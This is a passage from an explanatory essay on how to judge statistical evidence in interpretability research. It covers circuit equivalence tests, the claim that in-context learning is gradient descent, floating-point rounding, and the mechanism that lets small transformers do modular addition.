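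Later studies also compare their circuits with random ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. When the researchers ablated these circuits, the remaining edges reproduced the model's behaviour about as poorly as random circuits did. On two sets of exam questions, the remaining edges and the random circuits both scored between 0.1 and 0.2 instead of zero, so without the comparison the remaining edges might have seemed to matter.

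*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) selected attention heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, comparing them with random heads from the same layers. With one choice of replacement value, the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads. With values from other prompts, it scored 0.28 below the intact model's 0.55, while random heads scored 0.65 below. A final set of 189 heads easily beat random heads but also failed to match the intact model, scoring 0.89 above it.

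### Passing for lack of evidence

A test can fail to reject its null hypothesis because the null is true or because the data are too weak. A circuit passes the equivalence test when the null is not rejected, so a circuit that doesn't match the model is more likely to pass when there are fewer prompts. Suppose a circuit really outscores the model on only 24 per cent of prompts, like the name circuit. It would pass 73 per cent of the time with ten prompts, but only about 4 per cent of the time with 100.

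Stricter thresholds have the same effect. The name and docstring circuits failed the independence test with p = 0.01, but both would have passed if Shi and colleagues had required five sigma. The Bonferroni correction also makes it easier for a circuit to pass the minimality test, because showing that any one edge is unnecessary takes more evidence when the circuit has more edges.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. This matters most for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test on only 40 text sequences. The failures in the table are more informative than the passes, because too little data can let a circuit pass but rarely makes one fail.

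### Equivalence testing

To show that two things are nearly equal, a researcher has to make a meaningful difference the null hypothesis. She first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the hypotheses as

null: |Δ| ≥ δ, alternative: |Δ| < δ,

where Δ is the true difference. The usual method, two one-sided tests, dates from a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that Δ is −δ or lower, and the other that it is δ or higher. The researcher can claim equivalence only if she rejects both. She needs no correction for running two tests because, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

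Suppose a circuit's accuracy is 1 percentage point below the model's, with a standard error of 2 points, and the margin is 3 points. An ordinary test gives 1/2, or 0.5 sigma, and a two-sided p-value of 0.62. Many researchers would report "no significant difference". For the equivalence test, the observed gap is 4 points from one end of the margin and 2 points from the other:

- (1 + 3)/2 = 2 sigma, p = 0.023
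- (3 − 1)/2 = 1 sigma, p = 0.16

The result depends on the larger p-value, so the circuit fails the test. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points, which extends beyond the margin. The data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 4 points.

If exactly one of the two is right on about a fifth of prompts, a standard error of 2 points corresponds to roughly 500 prompts. More data can change the answer:

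| Observed gap | Prompts | Standard error | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 0.62 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Not shown |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.32 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| 1 | 12,500 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.00006 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Not shown |

With 12,500 prompts, the gap is significantly different from zero but too small to matter, so the circuit is equivalent to the model within the margin. The gap is now 2/0.4, or five, standard errors from the nearer end of the margin, so the test also demonstrates equivalence at five sigma. A stricter threshold makes an equivalence test harder for the circuit to pass. Despite their similar accuracy, the circuit and the model would often give different answers, since only one of them would be right on a fifth of the prompts.

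If the null hypothesis in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test were reversed, the researcher would have to show that the circuit's share of wins is between 40 and 60 per cent. No result from ten prompts could show this. With 100 prompts, the circuit would need 49, 50 or 51 wins.

The result depends on the margin, so the researcher should fix it in advance and say why she chose it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight high-scoring models using a margin of 5 percentage points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe across ten models using a correlation margin of 0.03, which was twice a tolerance taken from the data.

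If a researcher instead calculates the smallest margin her data would pass, she has bounded the difference but has not shown equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) draws this distinction. In one of its replications, the estimated effect was only −0.08 standard deviations, but the smallest passing margin was 0.43. The paper calls this result inconclusive, although an ordinary test would have found no significant effect.

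*Same behavior, different mechanism* also puts the burden of proof on the claim, so noisy data leave a claim uncertified. The researchers registered claims that at most k attention heads carry a model's answer, meaning that patching those heads changes the answer as intended more than, for example, 90 per cent of the time. They certified 220 of 223 claims in seven language models, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. Showing that *no* smaller set is enough took far more interventions, because it required ruling out every smaller set. Checking all pairs of heads in one model took 100,000 to 300,000. These tests show that the heads carry the answer, but not that they could do the task if everything else were ablated.

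### Are the rotations random?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from a test that did not reject its null hypothesis. The study compares nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70M. In most layers, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess. Once McCann applied the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's, the SAE again explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

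Part of this recovery may not involve shared features. In a smaller network, the SAE explained about 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in the activations after rotation, but it also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance. Comparing when features fire gives better evidence. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation.

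McCann also claims that the rotations are uniform random samples from all possible rotations. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 eigenvalues, points on a circle whose angles describe how far it turns. McCann pooled 28,672 eigenvalues from 56 fitted rotations and compared their angles with those of 5,120 eigenvalues from simulated random rotations. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0027, with a p-value of about 1.000.

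A p-value of 1 means that this test found no sign of a difference in the one property it examined. It does not make the null hypothesis likely, because many non-random rotations share that property. One example shifts each of the 512 coordinates one place along, moving the last to the front with its sign flipped. Its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced, and its distance from no rotation is √(2 × 512), or 32, close to the average of 31.99 that McCann offers as further evidence of randomness. McCann checked that the fitted rotations were not close to any reordering of the coordinates, which excludes this example, but the same rotation described in different axes could pass that check.

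The p-value is also unreliable, because the standard test assumes independent observations. If the null is true and the observations are independent, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value above 0.999 should occur about once in 1,000 tests. McCann found p ≈ 1.000 for all 56 rotations tested separately. Independent samples of the pooled size would typically differ by about 0.013, and the chance of a gap as small as 0.0027 would be less than one in 10¹⁵, roughly an eight-sigma result against the test's assumptions.

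Eigenvalues are not independent, because they repel one another. For a uniformly random rotation in an even number of dimensions, the joint density of the angles is proportional to

∏ (cos θⱼ − cos θₖ)², over all pairs j < k.

This is zero whenever two angles coincide, so the eigenvalues spread out much more evenly than independent points would. They also come in mirror-image pairs, so half of them add no information. McCann tests each rotation separately to address the concern about dependence, but this does not reduce the dependence between eigenvalues of the same rotation.

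A sound test would simulate thousands of uniformly random rotations, run the same comparison on each, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. The fitted rotations might well pass, but to claim that they are close to uniform, McCann would still need an equivalence test for whole distributions, such as those in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), whose null hypothesis is that two distributions differ by at least a set amount.

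Another of McCann's results fits poorly with uniform rotations. In intermediate layers, the feature directions of SAEs trained on different copies matched closely, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. A uniformly random rotation would send each feature in an unrelated direction, and with about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann explains the close match by saying that the rotation affects only how the SAE reads activations, but it should also rotate the directions the SAE uses to rebuild them.

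McCann set the study's four numerical pass marks before the analysis and is more careful about them. They apply to a small network that tracks nested brackets and to comparisons between copies of it.

| Measure | Pass mark | Main network against its specification | Between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, a near miss | 3 of 4 pairs pass |
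| Difference in weights (squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0, by construction | 0.26 to 0.30, fail |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, automatic | 0.52 to 0.69, fail |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, automatic | Same measurement as patching |

McCann reports the narrow failure without changing the threshold, and says that the three passes for the main network are trivial because the specification was a lightly rewritten version of the trained network and the prediction method matches the measured effects by a mathematical identity. None of the pass criteria tested whether the rotations are uniformly random.

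### Checking each step of an explanation

Shi and colleagues test which parts of a network matter, whatever those parts compute. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, tests the proposed computation itself. The researcher writes her explanation as a program with one step for each stage of the network. She also supplies rules for translating activations into the program's symbols and back. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* then requires four kinds of agreement, each with probability at least 1 − ε on random inputs:

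| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's state and the network's translated state after the first i steps |
| Component equivalence | The same states when the program performs only step i, starting from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program replaces its first i stages |
| Component replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program replaces only stage i |

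The prefix axioms are needed because small errors in separate steps can add up.

There is no fixed limit on ε. The researchers report it as the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate. If all n test inputs agree, then ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.26 for ten inputs and 0.0000374 for 80,000. Here a small sample counts against the explanation because it makes ε larger. Five-sigma confidence would raise the figure for 80,000 inputs only to about 0.00019.

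The researchers tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves the logic puzzle 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten conditions such as "A or not B", using up to five variables, and the network determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all, with 99.76 per cent accuracy. According to the proposed explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer test different assignments, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways, with decision trees and with a simpler rule in which a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the conditions.

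| Stage | Error in the internal state (ε) | Error in the final answer after replacing the stage (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the conditions | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 |
| Trying assignments, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Trying assignments, simpler rule | 0.309 | 0.0029 |
| Combining the results | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

The simpler rule is worse at predicting which neurons are active but better at preserving the network's answers, so a researcher who tested only the answers would have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons. Because all four axioms have to hold at every stage, the error for the whole explanation is the largest error, 0.182 with decision trees.

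These figures also depend on what counts as agreement. The result for reading the conditions is near-perfect only if "A or B" and "B or A" count as the same; if order matters, the error is 0.849. In a second network, which adds numbers modulo 113, the error was 0.000335 when the researchers treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. The error was 1 when they instead compared the states after rounding to one decimal place.

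## The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent

A test can show that an explanation closely matches a network, but some researchers make the stronger claim that the two are the same. The best-known example is the claim that language models learn from the examples in their prompts by gradient descent, the method used to train them. Part of this claim is an exact identity that can be proved in a few lines. The rest is about what trained networks do, and the evidence for it is weaker for networks that are more like real language models.

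### Learning without changing the weights

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then an unlabeled review. A large language model will often label the last review correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as learning from examples in the input without updating the model's parameters.

Gradient descent does update the parameters. An engineer measures the model's error on some examples with a loss function, calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, determines how far. Fine-tuning means doing this to an already trained model to improve it at a particular task.

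The claim is that a network's activations can have the same effect as a change to its weights. After reading the examples in its prompt, the network would answer as if it, or a smaller model inside it, had been trained on them.

### One gradient step as attention

The identity comes from linear regression. Each example i has a list of inputs xᵢ and a label yᵢ, and the aim is to find weights w for which w · xᵢ is close to yᵢ. For N examples, the loss and its gradient are

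L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If the weights start at zero, w · xᵢ is zero too, and one step of gradient descent gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ.

The prediction for a new input x_q is therefore

w₁ · x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

An attention head can calculate the same sum. It computes a key and a value from each earlier token and a query from the current one, then takes the dot product of the query with every key. An ordinary head passes these dot products through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention skips this step and outputs Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query). If the keys are xᵢ, the values are yᵢ, the query is x_q and the layer multiplies the result by η/N, its output equals the prediction above.

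Take two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and labels 2 and 3. The new input is (2, 1), and η = 1.

- Gradient descent gives w₁ = ½[2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)] = (2.5, 1.5), which predicts 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 6.5.
- For linear attention, the dot products with the new input are 2 and 3, so the output is ½(2 × 2 + 3 × 3) = 6.5.

The two methods agree on 6.5, but the weights (2, 1) fit both examples perfectly and predict 5. More steps would bring the prediction closer to 5. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction in which each extra layer performs one more step, changing the labels instead of the weights. The first layer subtracts its predictions from the labels, which leaves errors of −0.5 and −1. The second layer uses these errors as new labels and adds ½(−0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3), or −2, to the prediction, which becomes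 4.5. A third layer would make it 5.125.

This identity holds for any number of examples and any inputs. Testing it on a thousand prompts could reveal a bug in the code but would add nothing to the proof, so a p-value has no role here.

It depends on leaving out the softmax. With the same keys, values and query, softmax would give the two examples shares of 0.27 and 0.73, for an output of 2.73. A softmax head averages its values, so without further scaling it cannot produce 6.5 from 2 and 3.

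The layer can also be correctly described as kernel smoothing, so the identity does not single out gradient descent. The formula adds up the labels, weighting each by how similar its example is to the new input. Von Oswald and colleagues note this equivalence, but argue that it holds only for a single layer and that gradient descent better describes a deeper network that corrects its errors repeatedly.

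### Does training find this layer?

The identity shows that a suitable layer exists, not that training produces one. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied a single linear attention layer trained on random regression problems. The inputs came from a normal distribution, each problem had its own normally distributed w, and the labels contained no noise. They proved that the average loss is as low as possible when the layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can take longer steps in some directions than in others. If the inputs have variance λⱼ in direction j, the best step size in that direction is

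1 / [((n + 1)/n) λⱼ + (1/n) Σ λₖ],

where n is the number of examples and the sum runs over all directions. If every variance is 1, this is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of n/(n + d + 1), where d is the number of inputs. With ten examples and ten inputs, that is 10/21, or 0.48. But with two inputs whose variances are 4 and 1, the best step sizes are 0.20 and 0.63, so ordinary gradient descent, which has a single rate, is no longer the best the layer can do.

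Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allowed noise in the labels. They proved that when the inputs have equal variances, every layer with the lowest possible loss performs one step of gradient descent with a particular learning rate.

Their proof also shows that training produces one gradient step because that is the closest a single linear attention layer can get to ridge regression, the best possible predictor for these problems. Ridge regression solves for the weights directly and penalises large ones, which requires a matrix inversion that the layer cannot carry out. Mahankali and colleagues found that the same holds when the labels come from certain nonlinear functions, such as a neural network with random weights. The best layer still takes a gradient step on a *linear* regression problem, probably because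 the architecture prevents it from using any more complex pattern. Since gradient descent appears here because of the layer's limits, the result gives little reason to expect it in a large model.

Both theorems are about the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved in another 2023 paper that an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps reaches it. Real training takes finite steps and then stops, so its weights should be close to the theoretical ones but not exactly equal.

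The results for deeper networks are weaker. For two layers with restricted weights, Ahn and colleagues proved that the best network performs two steps of gradient descent, with a separate step size for each input. For more layers, they showed only that certain critical points correspond to preconditioned gradient descent. A critical point is a place where the loss is locally flat, and it need not be a minimum. In their experiments with three layers, the loss at these points was close to zero, so they may be the best solutions, though this is unproven. None of these theorems covers softmax attention or ordinary text.

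### How closely trained toy models match

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks and compared them with their own construction. Most tasks had ten examples with ten inputs each, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The theorems above assume normally distributed inputs, so they do not strictly apply to these networks.

They gave the constructed layer the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, they compared its predictions with those of a trained single layer, and compared how the two layers' predictions changed when the new input changed. The two layers agreed very closely, and over five training runs the trained layer had the same loss as gradient descent.

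Two different algorithms can make similar predictions, so they also compared the weights. After they corrected for scale, the average of the trained and constructed weights performed as well as either set alone. They then tested the trained and constructed layers on inputs larger than any in training, and both got worse in the same way. When they applied each layer up to 50 times in a row, with every update reduced to three-quarters of its size, the two losses fell together. The shared failures on larger inputs are particularly good evidence, because a different algorithm that matched on the training tasks would have little reason to fail in the same way. Even so, they claim only that the trained weights approximately match the construction.

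Deeper networks did not match plain gradient descent, because they did better than it. A network that applied the same layer twice beat two gradient steps. To explain this, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a variant called GD++, which transforms the inputs before each step:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ,

where X is the matrix of all the inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, which makes the problem easier for gradient descent. Choosing one extra number, γ, restored the match. For a network with five different layers, they had to fit a learning rate and a γ for each, and the predictions again matched almost perfectly. But they could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without increasing the loss, and the match was worse far from the training conditions.

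GD++ is a real improvement because the way the first formula failed suggested a better one, but each number a researcher can adjust makes a close fit less surprising. GD++ also resembles a crude version of the matrix inversion used in direct methods such as ridge regression. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues found that small transformers behave like gradient descent but larger ones behave like ordinary least squares. If the labels contain no noise, gradient descent from zero eventually reaches the least-squares answer, so agreement on the final prediction cannot distinguish the two methods.

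The match was also worse when the networks included standard transformer parts. A layer with one softmax head did not do as well as gradient descent. With a second head, the two heads' distortions partly cancelled, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales each token's vector, also reduced the agreement. In another experiment, each input and its label came as separate tokens, which is more like ordinary text. A two-layer network then matched one gradient step, not two, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each label into the same token as its input.

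More recent work studies softmax attention directly. For example, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by *kernel* gradient descent, in which a more general measure of similarity replaces the dot product xᵢ · x_q.

### Large language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the case that ordinary language models learn from prompts by "implicit finetuning". If the softmax is left out, a head's output for a query q is

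(W₀ + ΔW) q,

where W₀ comes from the tokens of the question and ΔW is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over the tokens of the examples, with vᵢ and kᵢ their values and keys. This looks like a weight matrix W₀ after an update ΔW. But linear attention to *any* earlier text can be written this way, including text with no examples in it. The algebra does not show that ΔW reduces a loss, which is what would make it a step of gradient descent.

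Their experiments therefore matter more. They gave two GPT models up to 32 examples of each of six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples in the same order, changing only the weights that produce keys and values, and compared the results.

| Measure | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Random baseline |
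|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | Not reported |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 |
| Rank correlation between the attention paid to example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because in-context learning made the model more accurate. On one sentiment task, the smaller model was wrong on 29.5 per cent of reviews without examples and 7.3 per cent with them. In-context learning must therefore have corrected at least three-quarters of the model's earlier mistakes, so it was bound to share many corrections with fine-tuning, whatever the mechanism.

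The cosines are well above chance. In 2,048 dimensions, for example, a single cosine of 0.186 would be more than eight standard deviations from zero. But the two updates would still be 79 degrees apart, close to a right angle, and only about 3.5 per cent of one update's squared length would lie in the direction of the other. A rank correlation of 0.193 means that the two methods put a pair of tokens in the same order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

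These results show that in-context learning and fine-tuning push the model in somewhat similar directions, which might be expected of two methods that improve its answers on the same task. Random updates are also an easy baseline to beat. A stricter control would repeat the comparison in a network with random weights, which cannot learn from its prompt.

Dai and colleagues also used their theory to design a new form of attention by analogy with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. It raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. They count this as further support, but they also note that the change gives recent tokens more weight, which was already known to help language models. That alone might explain the improvement.

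Shen and colleagues argue against the equivalence. They object that most earlier work showed only that *some* transformer weights can implement gradient descent, usually after training on nothing but regression problems. It does not follow that a model trained on ordinary text does the same.

Their most direct argument is that gradient descent on the whole set averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, while reordering the examples in a language model's prompt can change its answers considerably. In the worked example above, swapping the two examples still gives 6.5. Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on one example at a time, which can make the result depend on order. So Shen and colleagues also tested two variants of gradient descent that work this way on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, using ten orderings of eight news articles. In-context learning was still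 much more sensitive to order.

This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the examples as they appear in the prompt, but not every version of the idea. In a language model, each token's vector contains information from the tokens before it, so reordering the examples changes how the model represents them. A later layer could perform an exact gradient step on those representations, and the answer would still depend on the order.

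Some of their other arguments are less convincing. They calculate that the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros in a model of LLaMA's size, and show that LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. But the construction is not unique, because the layer's output depends only on certain products of the matrices. Writing the same layer in different coordinates would fill in most of the zeros.

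Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's outputs after in-context learning with its outputs after fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. This is evidence that the methods differ, but Shen and colleagues think their fine-tuning overfitted. It ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples, while Dai and colleagues used a single pass. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 examples, accuracy on the news task rose from 42 to 69 per cent. They also tried fine-tuning parts of the model, but could not test every part that might contain a smaller model. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

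Dai and colleagues reject the hypothesis that in-context learning and fine-tuning are unrelated, and Shen and colleagues reject the hypothesis that they are the same. Both groups can be right if the two processes are loosely similar.

### Why no significance level shows exactness

Suppose a researcher compares a network's output with a formula on 1,000 independent prompts and finds a correlation of 0.99. On the usual approximation, the distance from zero is

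arctanh(0.99) × √(1,000 − 3) = 84 sigma.

This leaves no doubt that the network and the formula are related. But with a correlation of 0.99, the formula explains 0.99², or 98 per cent, of the variance in the output, and leaves 2 per cent unexplained. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is √0.02, or about 0.14. Rejecting the hypothesis of no relation therefore doesn't show that the network computes this exact formula, because it could instead compute any of infinitely many close approximations.

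Even a correlation of 1 would not show that the formula is right. If the network's output were always twice the formula's prediction, the correlation would be perfect, but the formula would be wrong on every prompt where the output isn't zero.

She might instead make the exact formula her null hypothesis and test whether the data reject it. If she measures the average difference between network and formula with a standard error of s, she will rarely detect a true difference much smaller than s. Failing to reject the formula therefore shows only that any average difference is probably no larger than a few times s. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so she needs a million times as many prompts to make it a thousand times smaller, and it still won't be zero. As in the circuit tests, a stricter threshold only makes it easier for the formula to pass, and an equivalence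 test needs a margin above zero.

Counting failures has the same limitation. If the formula matches the network, to within rounding, on all of n random prompts, the earlier calculation for a perfect record gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 1,000 successes, the failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. After a million, it could still be three in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. At five sigma, the upper limit rises to about 15/n. The upper limit never reaches zero, and it applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If the domain is small enough to check every prompt, the researcher doesn't have to generalise from a sample.

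A Bayesian could become nearly certain that an exact formula holds, but only if she had given it some probability beforehand. For a trained network, that usually requires a reason to expect the formula to hold exactly. Training adjusts weights by small amounts and stops when the loss is low enough, and nothing in that process makes a weight exactly 1 when 1.0003 would give almost the same loss. If the architecture forces the identity, as in the constructed layer, it can be proved algebraically without an experiment.

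### One deviation is enough

An exact formula is much easier to refute than to confirm, since a single reproducible difference larger than rounding error is enough.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant binary digits, and how much they round depends on the format. Language models often run in bfloat16, which saves memory. Scientific checks more often use float32 or a more precise format.

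| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Gap between 4 and 8 | Largest relative error from one rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.031 | 0.4% |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000006% |

In bfloat16, the next number after 6.5 is 6.53125. If a formula predicts 6.5 and the network computes 6.51, bfloat16 stores both as 6.5 and the formula looks exact.

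Rounding can also create differences where none exist. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order of the examples could therefore slightly change the result even in a layer that performs a perfect gradient step. These errors accumulate in long sums, and they can be large compared with the final result when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

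A simple check is to run both sides again in float32 with the same network weights. A discrepancy caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of roughly 65,000, because float32 has 16 more binary digits. A real one should stay about the same size.

### A pattern that holds seven times

In 2001, the mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein described a sequence of integrals that shows how misleading a perfect record can be. The first three are

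∫ sin(x)/x dx = π/2

∫ sin(x)/x × sin(x/3)/(x/3) dx = π/2

∫ sin(x)/x × sin(x/3)/(x/3) × sin(x/5)/(x/5) dx = π/2,

where every integral runs from zero to infinity. The pattern continues with factors for 7, 9, 11 and 13, so the answer is exactly π/2 seven times in a row. With the factor for 15, it is smaller than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The reason is easiest to see with random numbers. The factor sin(x/3)/(x/3) is the average of cos(xu) over all u between −1/3 and 1/3, and the other factors work in the same way. Let S be the sum of a random number between −1/3 and 1/3, another between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, one for each factor after the first. The whole integral is then the average over S of

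∫ sin(x)/x × cos(xS) dx,

which is π/2 if S lies between −1 and 1, and zero if it lies outside. The answer is therefore π/2 multiplied by the probability that S lies between −1 and 1.

With terms through 1/13, the largest possible value of S is 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13, or 0.955, so the probability is exactly 1. Adding 1/15 raises the maximum to 1.022, so S can fall outside the range, but only if all seven random numbers are very close to their limits on the same side. The chance of that is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 68 billion.

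A researcher who checked the eighth integral by drawing a million values of S would almost certainly find no failures. She could correctly conclude that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but not that it is zero. Calculating the integral in float32 wouldn't reveal the failure either, because the relative error is about 4,000 times smaller than the rounding error. Only the proof shows where this pattern ends, or where it ends in a variant with an extra factor of 2 cos(x), which holds through the factor for 111 and fails at 113 by about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁸.

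### When an approximate law is enough

One can reply that an explanation need not be exact to be useful. Newton's law of gravity is not exactly right, but engineers use it to plan most space flights. Similarly, if one gradient step predicts a layer's output to within 1 per cent, it may explain nearly everything a researcher wants to know about that layer.

This reply is good and probably applies to the single-layer toy models. But a researcher who claims that a formula is approximately right should state how large the error is and for which inputs. For a trained layer, the claim might read: "On regression tasks with ten examples drawn as in training, the layer's prediction is within 0.01 of one gradient step on at least 99.9 per cent of tasks." (These figures are invented.) She can test this statement and tighten it as she collects more data. She should also report the largest error she found,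 because a few large failures may barely change an average, and a small error in one layer may grow in later ones.

The error is most informative when compared with the errors of rival formulas. A gradient step that predicts a network's output to within 1 per cent is a poor explanation if ridge regression predicts it to within 0.1 per cent. Plain gradient descent approximated the deeper toy networks fairly well, but GD++ approximated them better.

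An approximate law also supports fewer conclusions. If a layer performs gradient descent exactly, every theorem about gradient descent applies to it, including that the order of the examples doesn't matter. A researcher who has only an approximate match must check each property separately or prove that the error is too small to affect it. LLaMA's answers do depend on the order of the examples, so anyone who relied on the analogy with ordinary gradient descent would have been wrong about that property.

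## From statistical fit to proof in networks that do arithmetic

Small networks that do arithmetic are good for testing claims about exact formulas, because researchers know the correct output for every input and can often test them all. Even so, two groups published contradictory explanations of the same kind of network, both with strong evidence. Researchers later made progress by using the explanations to prove facts about the networks, a different kind of evidence from a smaller p-value.

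### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. The total goes back to zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus, so with a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 113², or 12,769, possible input pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

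From the network's weights and activations, they concluded that it places the numbers on a circle. It turns an input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the two angles using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

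If c is right, a + b − c is a multiple of the modulus. The angle is then a whole number of turns, and its cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
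| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency widens the gap between the right answer's score and those of the highest-scoring wrong answers. This matters more with a larger modulus. When the modulus is 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds up five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which gives its highest wrong scores to different answers. At frequency 14, the answer eight places from the right one scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. With equal weights, the five frequencies would give the right answer a total of 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

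### What the formula left unexplained

Nanda and colleagues measured how closely each part of the network matched this account, then replaced the part with its approximation. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Before any replacement it was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so that probability was almost always very close to 1.

| Part of the network | How well the account fits | Loss after replacing the part with its approximation |
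|---|---|---|
| Final scores (logits) | Explains 95% of the variance | Falls to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neurons in the MLP layer | One frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of 512 neurons | Rises by 3% (replacing those 433) |
| Map from neurons to logits | Leaves a residual under 0.55% of the map's size | Falls by half |

The map has ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

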